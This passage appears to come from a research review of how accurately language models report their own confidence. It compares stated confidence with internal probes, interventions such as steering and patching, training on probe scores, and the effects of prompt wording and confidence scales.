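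Later work has changed how we should read such disagreements. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887, but it was always positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Shifting the cut-off for this difference by a single number, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

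Most of this failure is in the fitted curve's midpoint, as with the forecaster whose 75% forecasts came true 44% of the time, and a smaller part is in its width. The averages for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 spreads apart in the model's output and 2.28 apart along the probe's direction. If the added spread is all noise, the output's error is a third larger than the probe's. For the 4-billion-parameter version, both figures were 3.74, so only the cut-off needed correcting. These figures describe yes-or-no answers about logic, so they don't measure how wide the margin is for a stated confidence.

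Disagreement between the two readings may also depend on when in a conversation we take them. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted to a model's first answers and left unchanged as the conversation went on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. An added margin measured after the first answer might therefore not hold after the user's next message.

### An imbalance that came from the cut-off

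Ghosh and colleagues found that a count of disagreements can easily mislead. On 831 items, they compared stated confidence with a confidence computed from the model's behaviour. The differences between the two scores averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114, so there was almost no bias overall. But with a cut-off of 0.5 for both scores, 90 disagreements went one way and 9 the other, which looks like a strong bias in the reports. This imbalance came largely from the cut-off.

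Suppose, for example, that 100 items have a behavioural confidence of 0.45 and a stated confidence of 0.55, while another 100 have 0.95 and 0.85. The average difference is zero. Yet the first 100 all count as disagreements in the same direction, and the second 100 count as agreements, though their scores differ by just as much.

The comparison includes no probe, so it doesn't measure the added margin, but it is relevant to how to measure that margin. A count at one cut-off doesn't separate the midpoint from the width, and it also depends on how many items happen to lie near the cut-off.

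### Sorting by agreement and by difficulty

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) came closer to sorting errors by distance from the boundary. Three models with eight or nine billion parameters answered questions about company filings, and Wang sampled eight more answers to each question. An answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it and as unsure otherwise. Wang compared a probe with token probabilities and with the true-or-false question about the model's own answer. The table shows how far the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the best of these signals on FinQA, the larger of two datasets.

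| Model | Confident answers | Unsure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.151 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.131 | 0.064 |

When all nine answers agree, the model's success rate is probably close to 0 or 100%, so the confident answers are mostly far from the boundary. Between 15 and 23% of them were wrong, often because the model found the right figures and then made the same mistake with them each time. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the probe's lead is largest far from the boundary. We would expect the opposite if the output only added a little noise.

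The difference between the results for confident and unsure answers should not be taken at face value. Token probabilities tend to reflect how strongly a model favours an answer, and sorting by agreement holds much of that constant. This makes them less able to tell confident answers apart, so the probe's lead there is partly a result of the sorting. Among unsure answers, whether a particular attempt is right depends partly on luck, which pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. A probe that read only the question scored about 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers and 0.62 to 0.64 on unsure ones, where the best output signal beat it for all three models. The unsure group also includes questions that the model almost always gets wrong, but in a different way each time.

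On TAT-QA, the smaller dataset, the probe's lead among unsure answers shrank to 0.006 for Qwen3-8B, and the other two models' output signals did better than the probe. Wang didn't test stated percentages on either dataset.

One task in Villuri and colleagues' experiments suggests the opposite. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long routes, which the model mostly couldn't work out, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the output's logit difference by 0.043. On short routes, which the model could partly work out, the difference was 0.118. This is consistent with the gap being widest at medium difficulty, but the evidence comes from one very small model and two groups of problems, not from success rates for individual questions.

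### Models that predict their own refusals

Refusal, like success at answering questions, has a boundary. A model that refuses harmful requests will always refuse some requests, never refuse others and refuse a few only some of the time. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test in which models predict whether they will refuse a request. The researchers then give the model variants of the request and compute the share it refuses. They class requests with a refusal rate of up to 20% as safe and those with a rate of 80% or more as harmful, with "leaning" groups at 20–40% and 60–80%.

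This design does sort verbal reports by distance from a boundary. The researchers scored the predictions by d′, a measure of sensitivity that compares how often the model predicts a refusal when it refuses with how often it predicts one when it complies. Sensitivity fell substantially near the boundary, most for GPT-5.2.

Part of that fall would occur even with perfect self-knowledge. A model with access to the exact refusal rate of every request could predict a refusal whenever the rate was above 50%. If half the requests have a rate of 10% and half a rate of 90%, it predicts 90% of its refusals and wrongly predicts a refusal in 10% of the cases where it complies, which gives a d′ of 2.56. With rates of 30% and 70%, the two figures become 70% and 30%, and d′ drops to 1.05 because the outcomes are less predictable, even though the model's self-knowledge is the same.

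At most one request per model was borderline, with a refusal rate between 40 and 60%, so the results provide little evidence about the middle of the curve. The protocol also doesn't include a probe on the same requests. Such a probe might lose just as much sensitivity near the boundary, in which case the added margin would be zero.

### How much direct evidence there is

No published study seems to sort the errors of both a probe and a verbal report by success rate, so nobody has directly measured the added margin for any language model. The Gemma study comes closest, with a probe, stated confidence and repeated attempts, but it breaks down only the verbal reports by difficulty.

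Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They could search a large question set for a few thousand questions that an open model answers correctly 10 to 90% of the time, then fit the two curves using at least 50 attempts per question. Until someone does this, estimates of the added margin have to come from average scores.

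## What interventions show about the path from internal state to report

Average scores show how much less accurate a report is than a probe, but not where the difference arises. A model might compute its report from the state that the probe reads and add errors on the way, or it might compute the report from something else. Correlations can't tell us which, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can learn more by changing a hidden state and checking whether the report changes too. They mainly use three methods:

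- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The vector is usually the average difference between the hidden states of two groups of answers, such as those with high and low stated confidence.
- Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run of the model. If the report moves towards the other run's report, that hidden state affects the report.
- Attention blocking stops the model from using one token position when it computes the hidden state at another. (Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions.)

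### How Gemma 3 27B arrives at a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate when it finishes its answer. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer and a request to rate its confidence by choosing a category such as "Almost certain". The model had to reply without reasoning first.

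The experiments center on two token positions. One is the line break directly after the answer, where the hidden state can't reflect the request for a rating because that request comes later. The other is the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating.

1. **Steering.** Adding a high-confidence vector at the line break raised the rating, and a low-confidence vector lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break did nothing.
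2. **Patching.** The researchers took high-confidence answers and replaced the answer tokens' vectors with averages, which pushed the rating down to the lowest category. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, most of all at layer 25.
3. **Swapping.** They moved the line-break state of a low-confidence answer into the run of a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Both shifts went beyond the disruption caused by swaps between answers of equal confidence, so the state carries confidence and not just the content of the answer.
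4. **Attention blocking.** For this test, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token.

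These results suggest that the model gathers its confidence from the answer tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked for it. This is probably not the only route, since blocking left most ratings unchanged. With the original prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, as well as on mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

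The researchers also intervened at the position just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token, but none of these interventions changed the rating. This is evidence against a simple ascent routine. Gemma's rating depends on a state that forms once the answer is complete, separate from the one that produced the answer, so a second error is possible.

### A rich evaluation that is no more accurate

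The stored state contains more information than the token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. In another analysis in the same paper, the line break explained about 75% and the position before the answer about 20%, so the exact share depends on the method. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, rather than merely registering how fluently it produced the answer.

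But this richer evaluation was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. If we converted this gap into noise as before, the report's own error would be about 0.7 times the spread of the token-probability scores. A copy of token probability with that much noise would still correlate with the original at about 0.8. The actual correlation was 0.32, even with all six measures combined, so the report can't be a noisy copy of token probability, and the model must compute it differently.

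### An accuracy signal that the report misses

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* seems to suggest the opposite. Miao and Ungar studied three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its success rate, then fitted a probe to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, although the prompt didn't mention confidence.

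That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't imply a narrow margin. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives them a standard deviation of 29 points. In the two-stage model, a correlation of 0.80 then corresponds to an error of

u = 29 × √(1/0.80² − 1) ≈ 22 points

and a margin of 1.645 × 22, or about 36 points. The probe would be reliable only for success rates above 86% or below 14%. On unseen questions, the probe explained at most 55% of the variance, which would imply a margin of about 43 points.

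Miao and Ungar also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. A second probe predicted these ratings from the hidden state. They then computed the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has good information about its chances of success but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

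A third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. The researchers compared the direction from the average low-confidence hidden state to the average high-confidence one with the direction from the average low-accuracy state to the average high-accuracy one. When the model only had to rate itself, the cosine between the two rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With the combined prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, meaning that the hidden states associated with high stated confidence resembled those associated with failure.

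Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem or from some other difference between the prompts. They suggest that activity related to effort raises the stated confidence on the hardest problems.

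### Orthogonal weights and correlated signals

How strongly the outputs of two probes are correlated depends on their weights, w₁ and w₂, and on the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together:

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The cosine between two probes' weights leaves out Σ, the covariance of the hidden states across questions. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation across questions is 0.9. One probe uses only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the correlation between the probes' outputs is 0.9. A report based on the second number would need only a slightly wider margin than a probe on the first.

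We would also expect a cosine near zero by chance. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B contain 3,584 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. To avoid relying on a single pair of directions, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random sets. This makes it less likely that the two probes share many directions, but angles between directions don't measure the correlation between signals.

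The cosine of 0.26 may be more informative here, because a difference between averages includes every feature that tends to accompany accuracy, while a fitted probe keeps only the combination that predicts it best. Two signals that rise and fall together can therefore have aligned average differences but orthogonal probe weights. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with stated confidence being weakly related to the accuracy signal rather than independent of it.

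### Steering the report towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar then tested whether steering a model's hidden states would make it state the probe's estimate. To make a steering vector, they gave the model each question with 11 versions of the request for a confidence rating, written to elicit different levels of confidence. For the same question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Because both groups contain the same questions, the vector can't simply reflect which questions are easy.

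The vector had a large effect on most models' stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with strong negative steering and 99.0% with strong positive steering. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was smaller on some datasets. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, its average was 52.6% with strong negative steering and only 64.1% with strong positive steering.

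To improve calibration, they chose a different steering strength for each question:

1. The probe estimates the success rate, and a correction fitted on other questions adjusts its scale.
2. A curve from the same questions gives the steering strength that produces this stated confidence on average.
3. The model rates its confidence 50 times with that amount of steering, and the researchers take the average.

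The table shows the results on mathematics problems in percentage points, so an ECE of 14.9 here is 0.149 on the scale used so far. The average error is the mean distance between a question's stated confidence and its success rate.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
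| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The average error is more relevant to the margin than ECE, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin can cancel out in ECE. The average error fell by half in Llama and by about three quarters in Mistral. Like ECE, though, it averages over all the questions, not just the borderline ones.

In this experiment, the models could express fairly accurate confidence once their hidden states were adjusted correctly, so the number scale and the final steps of the network are not the main obstacle. But the adjustment relied on an estimate from a probe trained on graded answers, and the experiment doesn't show that the models could have produced that estimate unaided. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses a probe in a similar way, but intervenes only on answers that the probe classifies as wrong and overconfident.

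### Reconciling the two findings

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the model's report draws on a rich self-evaluation, while in Miao and Ungar's it makes little use of the model's internal information about its chances of being correct. The timing of the question explains part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating after the model answered, while Miao and Ungar asked before, when there was no completed answer to evaluate and no stored state to retrieve.

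Model size is a weaker explanation. Miao and Ungar caution that their results may not hold beyond 8 billion parameters, but Kumaran and colleagues found the stored evaluation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as well as in Gemma.

Training probably affects how closely a model's stated confidence follows its internal state. The cosine below 0.04 comes from a base model, which has had no instruction training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* followed Llama-3.1-8B from the base model through instruction training to further fine-tuning. At each stage, stated confidence agreed more closely with the model's uncertainty between answer options, and the directions for the two became aligned. This contrasts with the orthogonal weights, but the comparison here is with the model's own uncertainty, not its accuracy. In *DualStake* (2026), patching in the average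 hidden state of correctly answered questions raised the stated confidence of the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on the base version.

Instruction training doesn't replace the mechanism, though. Miao and Ungar applied a steering vector from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the instruction-trained version, whose average stated confidence then ranged from 11.4% to 95.8%, compared with 87.8% without steering.

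What the model evaluates may matter more than any of these differences. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later decided whether to show each answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Token probability showed no reliable difference between the two.

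Some of that difference would arise anyway. If a model withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 70%, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly, even if it predicted correctness badly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49).

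Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. The test doesn't establish that, because noise affecting both the rating and the later decision would produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the margin for error. In both cases, something unrelated to correctness affects the report. It also predicts a separate decision, so it can't just be chance in the choice of words, and averaging repeated reports wouldn't remove it.

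Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B fit this account. At the position right after the answer, a probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The cosine between their weights was −0.01, so the two directions were nearly orthogonal even in a larger, instruction-trained model that had already answered. Timing, size and training therefore can't fully explain the near-orthogonality. But the two findings are compatible if the stored evaluation is mainly about whether to stand by the answer, because a model could then retrieve that evaluation perfectly and still give a report that is only loosely related to correctness.

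The 0.66 also limits how much the report could have left out. Stated confidence and token probability together predicted correctness about equally well, so this hidden state had little linearly readable information about accuracy beyond what the outputs contained.

Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar separation in ordinary answers, where the model isn't asked to state its confidence as a number. A single linear feature controls how uncertain an answer sounds, and it correlates only moderately with the model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer.

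### Whether actions follow the internal state more closely than words

If stated confidence is a poor summary of the hidden state, the model's actions might reflect that state better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B from questions where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and questions where the two probabilities were close. Steering along this vector changed the abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other.

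The size of this effect is not very surprising, because the vector comes from the contrast between answering and abstaining. With strong low-confidence steering, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With strong high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If steering didn't change the answers themselves, the model got about 51% of the additional questions right, which means the answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave.

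In the same study, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a confidence score based on token probability. Given the hidden state, neither score helped predict the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both scores are incomplete readings of a richer state. The position before the answer had little influence on ratings in the trivia experiments, but in multiple choice the model has already seen the possible answers by then. The additional content in the hidden state was about confidence rather than which answers were right, since a probe for correctness on this state had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token-probability score.

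Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied a different action, self-correction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers probed the hidden state at the line break after the first answer, before the instruction to check it.

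Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted whether the model would recognise the mistake with an AUROC of 0.74. The probe reached 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis. The researchers used patching to confirm that the state can affect the judgement. When they replaced the answer tokens with averages, the model almost lost its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with d′ falling from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break state at layer 30 brought d′ back up to 0.89. Replacing only the line-break state with an average did not reduce the model's ability, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. Probes could also read the upcoming judgement at some later positions where patching had no effect.

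In this sense, the model's actions follow its hidden state more closely than its words do. But the probe was trained to predict the model's judgement, which gives it an advantage over a confidence rating that was not. This also doesn't mean that the action is a better guide to whether an answer is right. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. As a two-valued score for correctness, these verdicts have an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for the stated confidence.

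Decisions to withhold an answer were no better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran found that abstention was between 2.8 and 22.4 percentage points more common after wrong answers than after right ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of stated confidence. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because a yes-or-no decision can't rank answers as finely. Still, these figures provide no evidence that relying on a model's abstentions would allow a narrower margin for error than relying on its stated confidence.

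The hidden state contained information about whether a correction would succeed that the model's words and actions did not express. When the model changed a wrong first answer, the second answer was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence barely predicted which of these corrections would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.52, and the model's verdict on its first answer was no better. The line-break probe reached 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar probe reached 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the best combination of outputs. The model makes little use of this information when it decides whether to revise.

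### Training the report on the probe's output

If a model loses information between the hidden state and the report, training might repair the connection. Cacioli tested this in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, probes had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, while the average stated confidence was around 95 to 99%. Cacioli fine-tuned each model to state its probe's scores.

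In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the trained reports recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. A figure above 100% means the report ranked answers better than the probe that supplied its targets. At 70 billion parameters, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap. That result is based on the probabilities the model gave to different confidence values rather than the number it stated, so a user who sees only text might benefit less. Patching at the position where the model states its confidence moved the effect of training in both directions, while patching in the middle of the question did not. This supports the view that the untrained models had the information but didn't route it to the report.

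Xi and colleagues ran a second test with the probe that scored the York answer at 66.5%. They had Qwen3-14B write 20 answers to each training question, scored the answers with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score. In the York example, both mentions of 85 became 66. They then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of these rewritten answers. On three sets of questions unlike those in training, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the same kind of answers without replacing the numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores.

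Rescaling alone couldn't have raised the AUROC, but the trained reports still had twice the average calibration error (ECE) of the probe on the original model, which averaged 0.056 across the same three datasets.

Xi and colleagues found that training a model to report its actual success rates made its reports less accurate on unfamiliar questions (an ECE of 0.227) than training it to report a probe's estimates of those rates. Their explanation is that a model can learn to state what its hidden state encodes, but can only memorise differences in success rate that the state doesn't reflect. They traced most of the probe's advantage to how it ranked the training answers. When they isolated that ranking, 92% of the resulting improvement in Brier score came from questions far below the boundary, which the model almost never answered correctly, so the benefit for borderline questions is unclear.

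Training a model on a probe's scores also teaches it the probe's mistakes. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the model gave the same wrong answer to some questions regardless of the order of the options. The probe gave these wrong answers an average score of 0.67, and the trained reports were also too high.

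## How the way of asking changes the report's error

Training a report on a probe's scores requires a probe and access to the model's weights, but any user can change how they ask for a report. Some of the report's error comes from the request, because the model has to express its confidence as a number, usually replies only once, and responds to a particular wording and scale. Asking in a better way could remove this part of the added margin.

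### Favourite numbers

Models use few of the values on a confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

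If a model states a confidence of 100 for every answer, no rescaling can rank the answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats this as a failure of validity, not of calibration. But we may still be able to rank the answers using the probabilities that the model assigns to the different numbers it could state. Suppose that for one answer it gives "95" a probability of 90% and "90" a probability of 10%. For another answer, it gives "95" 60%, "90" 30% and "70" 10%. If it states the most probable number, both answers get 95. If we instead average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, the answers get 94.5 and 91.

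*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tests this weighting. The five most common values made up 92% of the plain reports but only 1% of the weighted ones. AUROC rose by 0.009, and AUARC, a score for selective answering, rose by 0.023.

AUARC is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. To compute it, we accept only the most confident answer and record the accuracy, then do the same with the two most confident answers, and so on until we have accepted them all. AUARC is the average of these accuracies.

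Ties make this calculation easy to get wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 100% confidence for ten answers, all of them right, and 95% for the other ninety, of which 54 are right. Someone who wants to accept 55 answers takes the ten and picks 45 of the ninety at random, so about 37 of the 55 will be right, or 67%. But the stated numbers fix only two points on the curve, 100% accuracy for ten answers and 64% for all hundred. A straight line between them gives 82% for 55 answers. The straight line gives an AUARC of 0.84, but the correct value is 0.73.

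The paper found this straight-line method in the published code of earlier studies. The method gives rounded reports an advantage that scores without ties don't get, so it can hide the benefit of a finer report.

Even when calculated correctly, the benefit seems small compared with the probes' lead. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes had an AUROC of 0.76 and reports 0.66 after the models had answered factual questions. The earlier conversion puts the report's added noise at 1.39 times the probe's own spread. Raising the report's AUROC by 0.009 would reduce this to 1.27. The 0.009 gain comes from other models and tasks, so the calculation only indicates the likely size of the benefit.

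A coarser scale may also help. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher meta-d′ than one from 0 to 100 in all seven models they compared, by 0.03 to 0.12. If all the variation within each group of answers is error, this would narrow the report's margin by 2 to 9%. But some of the improvement may come from the cut-off, because they counted a report as confident if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale. With the 90% cut-off, 19 and 20 count as confident on the 0–20 scale but only 10 does on a 0–10 scale, so changing the scale also moves the cut-off.

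Moving reports away from the extremes doesn't necessarily make them more informative. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a statement was before and after giving them a relevant new fact. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 configurations tested. But in most of them it also partly compressed the scale, reducing the probability's movement in the right direction by up to 13.7 percentage points.

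Training on a calibration reward doesn't reliably break the habit either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. They explain this with a formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from stating a given value:

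push = π × (u − J)

π is the probability that the model states this value, u is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the model's current average reward. If the model states "40%" once in a thousand replies, the push towards 40% is at most a thousandth of what it could be, even when 40% is the right answer. The researchers got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly across the whole scale. This removes the habit without a probe, but requires graded answers and access to the weights.

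### Chance in a single reply

Weighting numbers by their probabilities also removes the random variation in which number the model states, since the weighted average is what many sampled replies would average out to. A user who sees only text can repeat the request and average the replies instead.

Averaging repeated replies helps more when the replies vary more. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated self-ratings of the same question had standard deviations of 2.1 to 12.7 points in two of its settings. If the rest of the report's error has a standard deviation of 20 points, adding 2.1 points of independent noise widens the margin by less than 1%, while adding 12.7 points widens it by 18%. Averaging nine replies would reduce that 18% to about 2%.

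A user can also repeat the question itself and count how often the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared this method with verbal reports and probes on 842 questions. They measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Resolution was 0.064 for agreement among ten answers, 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 for a choice among five verbal labels. The probe may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it to predict disagreement among answers, not correctness.

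The models in that test had at most 7 billion parameters, and the order can reverse in stronger ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers reached only 0.765 and 0.790. Three further answers allow only four different agreement scores, so many answers tie. Agreement also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time, and four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight came back in all three further attempts.

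### Wording and scale

Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence. One version was a paraphrase, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The stated confidence changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and for 4 to 9% of answers it crossed an 80% cut-off.

If each wording adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference between two wordings is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The observed changes then imply that σ is between 3.8 and 7.4 points. The effect on ranking is less certain. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 with the new wordings, but there were only eight wrong answers, and moving one of them in the ranking can change AUROC by up to 0.125.

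Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, studied how rewording prompts affects confidence in 11 models. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence. The second score corresponds to an average standard deviation of 8.7 points, close to the estimate from Meyer and colleagues' data. A high score doesn't prove that a report is good, because a model whose stated confidence is always 95% would score a perfect 1.

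Larger changes to the request have larger effects. Ghosh and colleagues let their models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than passing whenever p is above two thirds. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time. As with the prompt that asked for a solution and a rating together, a new format may change what the model computes as well as how it expresses the result.

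Small changes of wording matter less in stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the replies in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. If both replies are noisy copies of one signal, the noise's spread is 0.37 to 0.44 times the signal's. The same calculation gave a ratio of 2.6 for the very different formats that Ghosh and colleagues used on small models.

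The choice of scale can make reports worse. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, the models crowded their reports closer to the top rather than spreading them over the new range. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of its reports were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are.

Overconfidence, by contrast, can persist when the wording changes. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. When the researchers asked for a percentage in a differently structured question, all five models stayed overconfident, and the gap changed by less than 10 points in four of them. Averaging over wordings would barely reduce such a bias, but moving the cut-off could correct much of it.

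### The same problem in token probabilities

Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability also depend on how researchers calculate an answer's probability from its tokens. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8, and another consists of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The longer answer ranks below the short one if researchers multiply its token probabilities, which gives 0.66, but above it if they take the geometric mean, which gives 0.9.

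In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang held the verbal prompt fixed and varied how they read the token probabilities of the same answers. The method could change whether stated confidence or token probabilities looked better, even though the answers and stated confidences stayed the same. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. One found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while another found token probabilities better for less common questions.

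The choice of method also affects probes. The score of Orgad and colleagues' probe depended heavily on which token it read. An added margin therefore always describes the difference between two particular ways of measuring, and a poor choice of either one can shrink or inflate it.

### Ratings of internal states

A better way of asking might also improve a model's reports about its own state, which can't be checked against known correct answers. Martorell and Bianchi tracked a model's ratings of its own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from the first to the tenth turn of a conversation. They compared these ratings with probe readings of the hidden state, taken before the model received the request for a rating.

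The ratings mostly did not track the probes' readings. In one model, the focus rating rose by 1.58 points on the 0–9 scale while the probe's reading barely changed. In another, the rating rose by 0.29 points while the probe's reading fell by 0.55 standard deviations. Rounding can hide a small change in a state, but it is unlikely to raise a rating by 1.58 points when the state hasn't changed.

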